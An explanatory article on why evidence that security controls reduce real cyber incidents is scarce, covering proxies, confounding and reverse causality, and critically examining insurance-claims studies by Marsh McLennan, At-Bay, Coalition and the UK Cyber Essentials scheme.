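# Why evidence that security controls reduce real incidents is so scarce

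## What would count as evidence that a security control works

A security control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit attacks on computer systems. Some controls are technical, such as patching (installing a vendor's fixes for known flaws) or multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Others involve people and procedures, such as staff training or a rehearsed plan for responding to an attack. Standards bodies and governments publish long lists of controls, and organisations spend heavily on them, but it is much less clear how far each one lowers the chance that a real attack succeeds. In 2024 the White House office that coordinates US cyber policy told federal auditors that outcome measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". Scott (2025) agrees in *Counting the Costs*, a report for the Atlantic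 Council think tank.

The same gap is appearing with AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, such as reading mail, running code or making payments. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Developers are now building defences against it. People have asked for decades whether firewalls and password rules reduce the number of successful attacks, and the same question applies to these defences.

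### Outcomes and proxies

An incident is an attack that succeeded to some degree, but researchers set the threshold differently. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) counts an event only when it crosses the organisation's own threshold for incident handling and forces a formal response, such as containing the intruder. Insurers count claims, which by definition involve a loss. Academics without access to such records often count infected machines, including laptops that the security team cleans within an hour and that may cost the firm very little. Incident rates from different studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

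Outcome data are records of incidents and losses in real organisations. Scott uses a narrower definition, in which only harm counts as an outcome, such as money lost, systems down or people hurt. In Scott's scheme, the number of incidents is an "attribute" of the digital ecosystem, like the number of known software flaws. This distinction has some merit, since a thousand trivial incidents can matter less than one that closes a hospital. But many existing studies measure incidents and not harm, and excluding them would leave very few studies.

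Much of what firms and governments measure is a proxy for incidents or harm, something easier to observe that ought to move with them. Examples include whether an organisation passes an audit, whether a product blocks an attack in a test, and how many flaws a team finds. Each of these can be useful to the people running a system, but each can also fail to track incidents or harm.

Audits are weak evidence that a security control works. *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls* (Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues, 2016) observed that the controls experts regard as essential generally had no framework for quantifying their benefits, so the real value of complying with them was unknown. Counts of flaws are no better as evidence because, as Scott points out, a high count reflects an unknown mix of bad software and good searching.

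Security controls that do well in a test may protect firms much less in practice. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) discusses an evaluation of Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme of basic controls. Its researchers invented four firms and their networks, then drew 200 flaws at random from a list of ten thousand real ones. Of these, 137 could have affected the invented firms, and the scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137. But the researchers assumed that firms install patches promptly, which they often don't. They also drew flaws at random, whereas attackers choose which flaws to use and only ever exploit about 5% of known ones. If the remaining 1.5% includes flaws that attackers favour, the protection in practice could be far lower than 98.5%.

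A proxy can even improve while security gets worse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used to recommend passwords with mixed characters and frequent resets, and any auditor could check that a firm enforced both. According to Scott, users responded by rotating among near-identical passwords and adding "123!" to the end, attackers compiled dictionaries of these habits, and accounts at firms that complied became easier to break into.

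Government strategy has also relied on proxies. Scott notes that the implementation plan for the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy measured progress by whether agencies had enacted the proposed policies and found a budget for them. In *Cybersecurity* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the lack of outcome measures. Staff at the cyber director's office said that developing them was not realistic at that point. GAO disagreed, pointing out that the Treasury already collected data on the number and dollar value of ransomware-related incidents, which totalled about $886 million for 2021. The cyber director's office agreed with GAO's recommendation but had not fully carried it out as of August 2025.

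### From a count of incidents to an effect

Even a perfect count of incidents is not enough to show whether a control works. A control's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened to the same organisations without it, and this second quantity, the counterfactual, can never be observed. Scott's example is the US campaign to disrupt ransomware gangs through sanctions, prosecutions and attacks on their infrastructure. The government stepped up the campaign, and Microsoft's measurements appeared to show ransomware attacks nearly tripling. Both facts would fit if the campaign failed, if attacks would otherwise have quadrupled, or if the gangs moved on to softer targets and the total stayed where it would have been anyway.

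Researchers have to use other organisations to estimate what would have happened without the control. The cleanest way is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which organisations get the control, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. Without a trial, researchers compare organisations that chose the control with organisations that didn't, and the reliability of the comparison depends on how similar the two groups were to begin with.

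That comparison needs a denominator, which is the whole group at risk, including the organisations that had no incident. Without it, the same set of breaches could fit either a helpful control or a harmful one. Suppose investigators look into 100 breached firms and find that 70 ran endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that monitors computers for signs of an attack and can block it. If the 100 came from a population of 10,000 firms, of which 9,000 ran EDR, then 0.8% of the firms with EDR had a breach, against 3% of the firms without, and the software looks effective. If only 5,000 ran it, the rates are 1.4% and 0.6%, and it looks harmful.

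Incident rates in cybersecurity are hard to calculate because both the denominator and the numerator are uncertain. In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) ask whether the population at risk consists of users, devices, accounts, networks or organisations, and find no agreed answer. They also write that nobody knows how many data breaches occurred last year, because organisations define "breach" differently, report inconsistently and miss many intrusions. Doctors, by contrast, report measles to a central body under a standard case definition. Detection controls further complicate the count. A firm that installs EDR will start to see intrusions it used to miss, so its recorded incidents can rise in the same year its security improves.

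The next problem is confounding, in which a third factor affects both who adopts a control and who suffers attacks. The obvious one is size. Large firms can afford more security, and they also have more machines to attack and more money to steal. Here is an invented population of 2,000 firms in which the control works.

| | Firms with the control | Of these, had an incident | Firms without it | Of these, had an incident |
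|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Small firms | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| All firms | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 46 (4.6%) |

Among large firms, those with the control have a third fewer incidents, and among small firms, half as many. But in the bottom row, which combines both sizes, firms with the control have nearly twice the incident rate of firms without it. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because four-fifths of the firms with the control are large and four-fifths of the firms without it are small, so the bottom row mostly compares large firms with small ones.

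An analyst who knows each firm's size can correct for it. If all 2,000 firms had the control and the rates for each size held, there would be 100 incidents among the large firms and 10 among the small, or 5.5% overall. If no firm had it, there would be 150 and 20, or 8.5%. On these numbers, the control prevents 60 of 170 incidents. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would advise firms to drop it.

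The repair works because the firms in the table differ only in size. Real firms differ in many ways at once, and some of the differences are hard to record. Woods and Seymour note that financial firms invest in the top controls and still suffer a high rate of incidents, because attackers target them more. Confounding can also make a control look more effective than it is. In one set of ransomware cases that they cite, 69% of victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of victims without it. A second login factor does not restore locked files, so the more likely explanation is that firms with MFA were better run in general and had also maintained their ability to recover.

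The last problem is reverse causality, in which an incident leads a firm to adopt the control. Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023) treat it as the main obstacle to measuring the effect of precautions in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, a study of Israeli firms, because many firms invest only after something has gone wrong. This can make a useless control look very harmful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have a control that does nothing. Over the year, 5% of firms suffer an incident whether they have it or not, which makes 5 firms with the control and 45 without. Twenty of those 45 then buy it. A survey in December asks each firm whether it has the control and whether it had an incident that year. It finds incidents at 25 of the 120 owners, or 21%, and at 25 of the other 880 firms, or 3%. Only the dates of the purchases and incidents could show that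 the control didn't cause the difference.

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of empirical research on cyber risk, show that simple correlations link higher security spending, and even installing updates, to more break-ins. The level of security turns out to matter once researchers account for how much threat and exposure each organisation faces.

### The state of the literature

Woods and Böhme also asked the central question: "Which security interventions effectively reduce harm?" They had gathered academic studies, which depend on the limited number of incidents that become public. Woods and Seymour quote their conclusion that an answer is "unavailable based on current evidence".

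Woods and Seymour tried again and got further. They had newer studies and added reports from insurers, brokers and security companies, which can see incidents and losses that never become public. They did not try to cover the security industry systematically, because they considered most of its white papers marketing.

A study had to meet three criteria to be included. Its data had to come from real systems exposed to real attackers, which ruled out mathematical models and invented firms. It had to test a security control, procedure or technology, so a study that only added up the cost of incidents did not qualify. And it had to measure an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, which excluded purely technical results such as whether an antivirus program recognises a particular strain of malware.

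These criteria are lenient, since they don't require a control group, random assignment or adjustment for size. Eighteen studies met them, eleven from industry and seven from academia.

Woods and Seymour took 128 variables from the eighteen studies, along with a coefficient linking each variable to an outcome. The studies defined and measured things too differently to average the coefficients, so Woods and Seymour grouped similar variables and looked for the kinds of control that repeatedly ranked near the top within each study. Attack surface, meaning the systems and settings that an outside attacker can reach, came first. A firm can shrink it by closing unneeded network ports or switching off risky services, for example. Speed of patching came second. The results for MFA conflicted. It cut account takeovers by 99% in a Microsoft study, but came last of eleven controls when the broker Marsh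 compared organisations by their insurance claims. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has it, and that the evidence would not support a law mandating any particular control.

Attack surface ranks first, but that ranking needs some care because part of an organisation's attack surface is simply its size, as Woods and Seymour note. In a study of web-hosting companies that they cite, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators together added only 3%. That finding concerns exposure, which no firm can reduce much without shrinking its business. Fewer results support the importance of the part that firms can reduce. One is Marsh's finding that firms without "hardening techniques" were 5.58 times as likely to file a claim as firms with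 them. Marsh did not adjust that figure for other differences between the firms, so the problem in the table of large and small firms applies to it in full.

Woods and Seymour acknowledge most of the other limits. Few of the studies could test causation, and none was a randomised trial. One study measured "hardening" with a general survey question, while another measured whether specific ports were closed. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure by scanning a network from outside, so there is little evidence for or against the controls inside a firm. Attackers change their methods, so old results may not hold. The industry reports were not conventionally peer reviewed and often leave out details of method. Woods and Seymour still think that correlation backed by technical understanding is a reasonable guide. This is persuasive for patching, since fixing a known flaw plainly makes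 it harder to exploit.

Woods and Seymour's answer to the worry about commercial bias is less convincing. They find it reassuring that companies with products to sell ended up recommending basic security upkeep rather than their products. But several of the reports came from, or drew on, companies that sell security scores based on network scans, and such scans measure attack surface and patching speed. Woods and Seymour both list Coalition, a cyber insurer, as an affiliation, Woods alongside a post at the University of Edinburgh. Coalition's own claims report is one of the industry studies in the review. The paper reports no conflict of interest. None of this makes the ranking wrong, but the people who produced it have ties to the industry that supplied the data.

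Evidence about security controls is far less precise than evidence about vaccines. During the Covid pandemic, people could compare a vaccine that cut risk by 97% with one that cut it by 91%, sometimes for a particular strain of the virus. In cybersecurity, estimates that compare whole classes of product are rare, and estimates that compare individual products are rarer still. This is partly because of the lack of trials and partly because security controls are less uniform than vaccines. Factories make every dose of a vaccine alike, and nurses give it in the same way each time, but "MFA" can mean a code that a few administrators enter once, on machines that then remember them indefinitely, or a prompt that every employee answers every day.

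Work since then has not produced a better ranking. Liu and Babar's review, *Corporate cybersecurity risk and data breaches* (online November 2024), covers 203 empirical studies from 12 disciplines, but it deals with all the causes and consequences of corporate cyber risk, and controls are only one part of that. *A systematic review of voluntary cybersecurity standards* (2025) ranks security measures, but by how often scholars study them. On staff training, *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns* (2025) reports that about 76% of the empirical studies it reviewed relied on students, simulated settings or convenience samples from single organisations. Marsh's parent company repeated its claims analysis in 2025, though Computer Weekly cautions that the results don't compare directly with those of 2023. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025)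 still describes a shortage of incident data that holds back both insurers and researchers.

Practitioners can't wait for this kind of evidence, and some have looked for shortcuts. CACR, a cybersecurity research centre at Indiana University, needed a short list of proven controls for assessing local governments. Its paper *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes a search for "gold standard" studies. CACR discarded many candidates, including government ones, that had published no method, and three sources were left. Each control scored a point for every source that recommended it, and twelve controls scored highest. This is a sensible way to shorten a very long list, but the score measures agreement among three publishers and doesn't include incident rates.

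### A five-item test for datasets

The difficulties above translate into five questions to ask of any dataset that might show whether a control works.

1. Does it hold outcomes, meaning incidents or losses in real organisations, under a stated definition?
2. Does it record the state of each organisation's controls, preferably how they are set up and not just a yes or a no?
3. Does it have a denominator, so that organisations with no incident are in it too?
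4. Does it give the order of events, so that a control bought after an attack doesn't count as one that failed to stop it?
5. Can outside researchers get access to it, to check the analysis and try their own?

The Cyber Essentials exercise fails the first question, however carefully the controls were specified. The Treasury's ransomware figures pass the first, but national totals of incidents and dollars don't show which victims had which controls, or how many similar firms escaped. The EDR example, with its 100 breached firms, fails the third, and the December survey fails the fourth. The fifth question is different because a dataset can fail it and still be sound. If the owner of a private dataset publishes only the conclusions, nobody else can tell whether the data is sound.

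A dataset that meets all five criteria can support a good study but doesn't guarantee one. The data on the 2,000 firms in the table could meet all five and still mislead an analyst if it didn't include firm size.

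## Insurance claims studies

Cyber insurers' records come close to passing the five-item test. A firm applying for cover has to describe its security before the insurer sets a price, and a firm that loses money has a good reason to report it. The insurer also knows every firm it covers, including those that never have an incident. The records therefore contain outcomes, the state of controls, a denominator and usually the order of events. They fail on access because insurers and brokers analyse the records themselves and publish what they choose, often in reports that also advertise their services.

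### How a claims study works

A claims study starts with the application for insurance. The firm answers a questionnaire about its controls, or the insurer scans the firm's network from outside for open ports, old software and known flaws. Some insurers do both. Over the following year, some of the firms file claims. An analyst then compares the claims frequency (the share of firms that filed a claim) among firms that had a given control with the frequency among those that didn't.

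Insurers can use questionnaires to ask about controls inside the firm, such as staff training, but they have to trust the answers. They can check controls directly by scanning the firm's systems, though only those that face the internet.

Claims are also rare. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) puts the claims frequency of the insurer Coalition at 1.54% for 2025. At that rate, 1,000 firms produce about 15 claims a year, which the analyst has to split between firms with the control and firms without it. Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders, so it can make comparisons that a small insurer can't.

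Insurance claims studies became practical only with the rise of ransomware. In *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, a talk to US state insurance regulators, Seymour and Woods (2024) explain that insurers used to worry mainly about data breaches, which were infrequent outside very large firms in certain industries. Few firms bought insurance, and the large ones that did had networks too different from one another to compare. Ransomware gangs attack firms of every kind, so claims rose, more firms bought insurance, and insurers began to scan applicants' networks. Even then, one underwriter they quote rebuilt a ransomware pricing model after the losses of 2020 "from my understanding and not from real data".

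Seymour and Woods list seven studies from 2022 and 2023 that compare security measurements with claims or incidents. Five relied on scans alone, and one, by the insurer At-Bay, combined scans with questionnaires. Only Marsh McLennan's study relied wholly on a questionnaire, and it ranks the widest range of controls.

### Marsh McLennan's ranking of controls

Marsh McLennan owns Marsh, a broker that arranges insurance for firms. Its 2023 paper *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched clients' answers to a questionnaire of several hundred questions with US cyber events from November 2020 to November 2021. An event was either a paid claim or a "notice of circumstances", in which the client told its insurer about a problem that did not end in an insured loss. Under this broad definition, 9.6% of organisations had an event in that period.

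The broker had a list of twelve types of control that insurers commonly ask for, and tested the nine it expected to affect how often attacks succeed. It left out backups, response planning and the management of suppliers' security because the study was about the frequency of events, not their severity. Its analysts then turned every answer into a yes or a no, choosing a cut-off where a question asked for a percentage. On one question about managing devices, for example, a firm had to cover at least 75% to count as a yes.

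For each question they calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = (share of firms answering no that had an event) ÷ (share of firms answering yes that had an event)

These were the ten highest signal strengths. A value of 2 means firms without the control had events twice as often as firms with it. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means firms with the control had more events.

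| Control | Signal strength | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce and reapply secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security, a forerunner of today's EDR | 2.23 | 82% |
| Security monitoring team with basic alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
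| Fake phishing emails to test staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Network intrusion detection | 1.67 | 88% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Opening email attachments in an isolated test system first | 1.56 | 75% |
| Monitoring team with 24-hour cover and other advanced features | 1.56 | 85% |

MFA was not on the list. Requiring it for remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25. The figure was 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data and systems, so firms with either of those protections had slightly more events than firms without it. Firms that answered yes to all three questions did better, with a group signal strength of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA works only when a firm implements it fully. That is plausible, because an attacker needs only one login without a second factor, and it would help explain why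 MFA does far better in studies of individual accounts. But firms that protect every login are probably also more thorough about everything else, and the calculation doesn't separate these explanations.

The analysts considered each control in isolation, ignoring whatever else the firm had. They warn readers not to multiply the ratios together, because the controls tend to occur in the same firms. Every ratio in the table therefore also reflects the effects of other controls.

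The two rows on patching suggest how large that credit can be. A seven-day target for fixing "critical" flaws has a lower signal strength than the same target for "high-severity" flaws, even though critical flaws are more severe. Suppose that every firm with the high-severity target also had the critical one, and that the 9.6% event rate applies to the surveyed firms as a whole. The published figures then imply that about 12% of firms with neither target had an event, compared with just under 10% of firms with only the critical target and 5% of firms with both. If the targets caused these differences, patching critical flaws quickly cut events by about a fifth, and patching high-severity flaws quickly as well cut the remainder by almost half. This is possible, because severity scores are an imperfect guide to which flaws attackers use. A simpler explanation is that the 24% of firms willing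 to set a seven-day target for high-severity flaws were unusually well run. The question also asked about firms' targets, which some firms presumably missed.

Industry is another likely confounder. Among educational organisations, 18.8% had an event, about twice the overall rate. Only 16% of them managed administrator rights on staff computers, compared with 35% of all organisations, and 63% had advanced endpoint security, compared with 82%. Marsh McLennan attributes the high event rate to the missing controls. But universities also have thousands of students on their networks and a culture of openness, which could lead to incidents whatever controls they use. The high event rate in education raises the signal strength of any control that is rare there, whether or not that control prevents incidents. Comparing organisations within each industry would have helped, but the company published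 only adoption and event rates by industry.

It also does not state that each client filled in the questionnaire before its event. If some did so afterwards, the ratios could partly reflect controls that firms bought in response to an attack.

### How fragile the top figure is

The hardening result received the most attention. Marsh McLennan (2023) announced that the study "directly links" controls to a reduced chance of an incident, and the report describes hardening as the most effective control "by a wide margin". Yet 96% of firms had hardening in place, so the 5.58 ratio depends heavily on what happened to the other 4%. The report doesn't give the number of firms in that 4%, the total sample size, the number of events behind any ratio or a margin of error.

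If the study covered 1,000 firms, 960 with hardening and 40 without, and 9.6% of all 1,000 had an event, a ratio of 5.58 would mean about 78 events among the 960 and 18 among the 40. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit such counts after allowing for chance, would run from 3.7 to 8.3. With 200 firms, only eight would lack hardening, and the ratio would depend on the three or four of them that had events.

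The uncertainty also grows if the outcome is rarer, as it is when a study counts only claims. The last row below assumes that 2% of firms with hardening file a claim.

| Firms in the study | Event rate with hardening | Firms without hardening | Events among them | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.1% | 40 | 18 | 3.7 to 8.3 |
| 200 | 8.1% | 8 | 3 or 4 | 2 to 14 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 40 | 4 or 5 | 2 to 15 |

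In the last row, five claims among the 40 firms would give a ratio of 6.25 and three would give 3.75, so two fewer claims would be enough to change the headline result.

All three intervals stay above 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the finding, though it is a better explanation for why hardening ranks first. The analysts drew their list from a long questionnaire, and the highest of many noisy ratios is usually an overestimate, especially when one of the two groups is tiny. In the example with 1,000 firms and a 9.6% event rate, the interval for managing administrator rights would run from 1.7 to 5.0, which overlaps with the interval for hardening, so the "wide margin" may not exist.

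If the overall event rate applies, about 45% of the firms without hardening had an event in a single year, and it is hard to believe that one missing tool caused so many. By 2021 nearly every client had some means of enforcing secure settings, and the few that had none probably lacked many other controls too.

### When nearly every firm has the control

*Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* summarises new results from the same questionnaire, which Marsh McLennan published in August 2025. EDR now ranked first, followed by logging and monitoring, then staff training and phishing tests, then response planning. Hardening and the management of administrator rights, the top two in 2023, were not in the top four. The two rankings aren't directly comparable, because the later one included response planning and was based on different questions, but the change is still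 a problem for a firm that set its budget by the 2023 ranking.

The new effects were also much smaller. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Each 25-point rise in the share of computers with EDR was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Going from no coverage to full coverage would compound to a fall of about 34%, whereas the 2023 ratio for advanced endpoint security corresponds to a 55% fall. Firms with MFA that resists phishing, so a fake login page can't capture and reuse the second factor, were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other MFA.

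The 13% result for rehearsals is the most revealing because rehearsals prepare staff for what to do after attackers get in, which is why the 2023 study left response planning out. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages good habits and stronger controls elsewhere. Rehearsed staff might also stop an intrusion before it becomes material. But one would also expect a difference of about 13% if rehearsals did nothing to prevent breaches and well-run firms simply held more rehearsals. If careful management alone can produce a difference that large, the 9% for phishing-resistant MFA and the 10% for each step in EDR coverage need to be adjusted for it before they can be read as effects of those controls.

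The questions changed between the two editions because adoption had risen. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of organisations with EDR rose from 82% to 91%, and the share with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. MFA adoption reached 90% to 100%. Since nearly every firm now says it has MFA, an analyst learns almost nothing by asking.

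The difficulty is partly one of sample size. Suppose a control halves the share of firms that make a claim each year, from 3% to 1.5%. If half the firms in a study had the control, the study would need about 3,000 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 98% had it, the study would need around ten times as many, because so few firms would be left for comparison. Those firms would also be unusual. A business that still has no MFA when its insurer, customers and software suppliers all press for it may be badly run, or may have too little online to need it.

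Insurers contributed to this loss of contrast. By 2023 they had made many of the controls a condition of cover. Seymour and Woods point out that when an insurer discovers that a technology leads to claims, it avoids firms that use it or makes them fix it, so the difference between firms shrinks in the next year's data. This is good business, but it gradually removes the comparison that revealed the problem.

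Asking how fully a firm has adopted a control is more useful to a security team than asking whether it owns the product. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), an account of the same study, describes better results for firms that set EDR to block attacks rather than just report them, for firms that automated patching, and for training with realistic phishing tests, where quality mattered more than the number of sessions. But comparisons by degree of adoption are more vulnerable to confounding, since firms need money and competence to deploy a tool on every machine and keep it well tuned.

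### Email systems and exposed devices

At-Bay and Coalition can observe some of their customers' technology directly, which is an advantage over relying on a broker's questionnaire. They have used this advantage mostly to compare products.

At-Bay based its first ranking of email systems on claims and breach notices from mid-2018 to May 2022, including those for other kinds of incident in which email was a significant factor. Seymour and Woods report that in At-Bay's 2023 analysis, 0.19% of firms running Microsoft's Exchange email software on their own servers filed a claim, compared with 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud service and 0.07% of those using Google's. The rate for firms with their own servers was more than twice the rate for Google's customers, a difference of 12 claims per 10,000 firms.

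Google has stayed ahead since then, but its lead has varied. At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings Report* (2024) found that Google customers' claims frequency was 54% below the average for email providers, compared with 41% below in the previous edition. A year later the gap had fallen to 29% because email claims among Google's customers had tripled, according to At-Bay's *6 key findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*. Claims among Microsoft's cloud customers rose 65%, leaving their frequency 13% above the average.

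The consistent order suggests a real difference between the two groups of customers, but the cause may be firm size rather than the email system. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) shows that in 2025 firms in its largest revenue band, above $100 million, filed claims 6.7 times as often as firms with revenue under $25 million. At those rates, if large firms make up 5% of one email provider's customers and 15% of another's, with small firms making up the rest, the first provider's customers will file 31% fewer claims even if the two providers are equally secure. That gap is slightly larger than Google's current lead. Seymour and Woods note that firms still running their own email servers usually have a reason for not moving to the cloud, such as old systems or complicated needs, and that reason could itself raise their risk.

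The effects are larger and easier to explain for devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and the equipment behind virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect from elsewhere. Coalition found that in 2023, businesses whose Cisco ASA devices were visible from the internet were nearly five times as likely to file a claim, and users of Fortinet devices were twice as likely. Businesses that exposed Remote Desktop Protocol, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from afar, without a firewall or VPN device in front of it were 2.5 times as likely. Coalition (2023) also reported that organisations using software its makers no longer supported had three times as many claims, and that policyholders with even one unresolved critical flaw in their software were 33% more likely to have a claim.

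Confounding surely affects these ratios too, since a firm that leaves an old device exposed is likely to neglect other things. But insurers also have evidence from individual claims. Investigators often establish how the attacker got in, and they have repeatedly traced ransomware to these devices. Gangs read announcements of new flaws and scan the internet for equipment that has them. The statistical association is much more believable because investigators can also follow attacks step by step through the suspected weakness.

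The ratios are not a stable measure of how dangerous a product is. TechTarget reports that the ratio for Cisco ASA devices was about 2.5 in 2021 and 2022, then almost doubled in 2023, when the ransomware gang Akira was exploiting flaws in them. By the second half of 2025, Akira had moved on to SonicWall devices. At-Bay found a SonicWall device in 86% of that year's Akira attacks on its customers, and Akira accounted for more than 40% of all At-Bay's ransomware claims. A buyer who switches brands because of last year's ratio may therefore choose a product that attackers target next. Seymour and Woods ask whether attackers choose such products because they are insecure or because they are popular, and whether gangs will still be attacking VPNs in three years.

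At-Bay also uses the Akira attacks to argue for monitoring. Sixty per cent of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product. The only victims whose systems were not fully encrypted had EDR with a managed service, in which outside analysts watch the alerts day and night. Two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at the weekend, and some went from entry to encryption in only hours or minutes, so there is good reason to think that a tool would fail if no one were watching it.

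The figures are weaker than that reasoning. At-Bay doesn't publish the share of all its customers that had leading EDR, so the 60%, like the earlier count of 100 breached firms, could fit either a helpful product or a harmful one. It also doesn't state how many victims escaped encryption, or how many firms with round-the-clock monitoring didn't escape it. It adds that no customers of its own monitoring service filed an Akira claim in 2025, but readers can't judge that result without knowing how many customers the service has and how many claims similar firms made. At-Bay analysed more than 100,000 policy years of data, so it could probably answer all of these questions. Nobody else can work out the answers, because At-Bay publishes its claims frequency as an index, with 2021 set to 100.

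### The 92% claim for Cyber Essentials

The British government has drawn a much bolder conclusion from insurance data. Cyber Essentials, the UK certification scheme, covers five basic areas: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malware and prompt updates. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a ministerial speech of October 2024, Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones, and that "we can now prove" the scheme improves security.

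A 92% reduction is a ratio of 12.5, more than twice the signal strength of hardening. The figure had appeared the month before in *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) by IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government. In the post *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. Neither the minister nor Anne W gives the number of policies or claims, or mentions any adjustment for size or industry.

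They don't describe the comparison group either, beyond calling it organisations without the certificate. The best clue is an earlier version of the claim, with a figure of 80%, which Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites from the Centre's 2023 annual review. That figure is based on claims from 2022 and compares certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. If the 92% comes from the same method, both groups are at least customers of one insurer with the same terms.

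The two groups would still differ in how they came to be insured. A certified organisation gets its policy free if it is based in the UK, has a turnover under £20 million, has certified its whole operation and opts in, as IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* explains. An uncertified one presumably paid for its policy. People who pay for insurance tend to expect that they might need it and remember that they have it, while someone who ticked a box for free cover during certification may well have forgotten it by the time of an attack. The free policy also pays only up to £25,000, and some certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had other insurance with a higher limit. After a serious attack they would probably claim on the other policy, and the provider of the free one might never hear about it.

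The change from 80% to 92% is also suspicious. It means that the claim rate for certified organisations fell from 20% to 8% of the rate for other organisations, a drop of 60%. The official's post describes the basic set of controls as unchanged since the launch, so the drop would need some other explanation, such as a small number of claims or a change in who held the policies. Nobody outside can tell which without the counts. The certificate may well reduce claims, but "prove" is the wrong word, and the size of the effect is unknown.

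The official evaluation, which the government published on the day of the minister's speech, mostly reports opinions. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held the certificate and 516 that never had, and interviewed 33 of the users. Among users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91% believed that the scheme had improved their confidence in being protected. The organisations without certification were similarly confident about their own security, and the evaluators acknowledge that overconfidence is likely.

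The survey has very little evidence on incidents. Among 315 users asked whether they had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% said yes, 35% said no and 57% found it too difficult to say. Users also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme. If they are right, part of any difference in claims is due to the kind of organisation that seeks certification. In early 2024, just over 31,000 of the more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

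The insurer behind the free policy could produce much better evidence from the records it has. It could publish the counts, compare certified and uncertified customers of the same size and industry, and check whether firms' claims fall after they gain the certificate or rise after it lapses.

### What claims leave out

Claims data exclude firms without insurance, which are unlikely to resemble insured firms. In a UK government study reported by Assured (2025), 34% of organisations without cyber insurance said one reason was that it was not a budget priority. Many of them probably spend little on security too, and a basic control might help them more than it helps a firm that already has ten others, but claims studies can't test this.

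Insured firms also don't report many incidents to their insurers. A policy usually has a deductible, the part of a loss that the firm pays itself, so a firm gains nothing by claiming for a loss below it. Assured reports that UK policyholders rarely claim even when eligible. In the government study, a fifth of information security decision-makers didn't know whether their organisation had a policy. Refusals by insurers seem to matter less. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, cites a global study in which 92% of the potentially covered losses that firms reported were covered. Most of the incidents missing from claims data are therefore ones that firms never reported.

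The deductible can also change what a study measures. Suppose that EDR doesn't keep attackers out but lets a firm catch them within an hour. The loss falls from $200,000 to $5,000, which is below the deductible, so the firm makes no claim. The analyst records a prevented incident, although the control only reduced the loss from one. This matters when combining claims studies with studies that count intrusions.

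Seymour and Woods call self-reported answers unreliable, and a firm that could lose its cover by answering no has a reason to answer yes. False answers can hide part of a control's benefit. Suppose 860 of 1,000 firms have a control and 5% of them have an incident, while 140 lack it and 15% of those do. Firms without the control then have incidents at three times the rate of firms with it. If 100 of the 140 wrongly answer yes, the incident rate among the supposed adopters rises to 6%, and the ratio falls to 2.5. Scans avoid this problem for the systems they can detect.

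Insurers' rejection of some applicants causes a subtler distortion that could make a good control look harmful. In a hypothetical example, MFA halves claims frequency everywhere, from 2% to 1% at well-run firms and from 8% to 4% at badly run ones. An insurer accepts any firm that has MFA, and half of these are well run, so their average claims frequency is 2.5%. It accepts firms without MFA only if they look excellent in every other respect, so all of these are well run and their claims frequency is 2%. The signal strength is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8, which is close to the 0.84 and 0.85 that Marsh McLennan found for two of its MFA questions. Nobody has shown that this kind of selection produced those results, but insurers were more likely to refuse firms that lacked the main controls.

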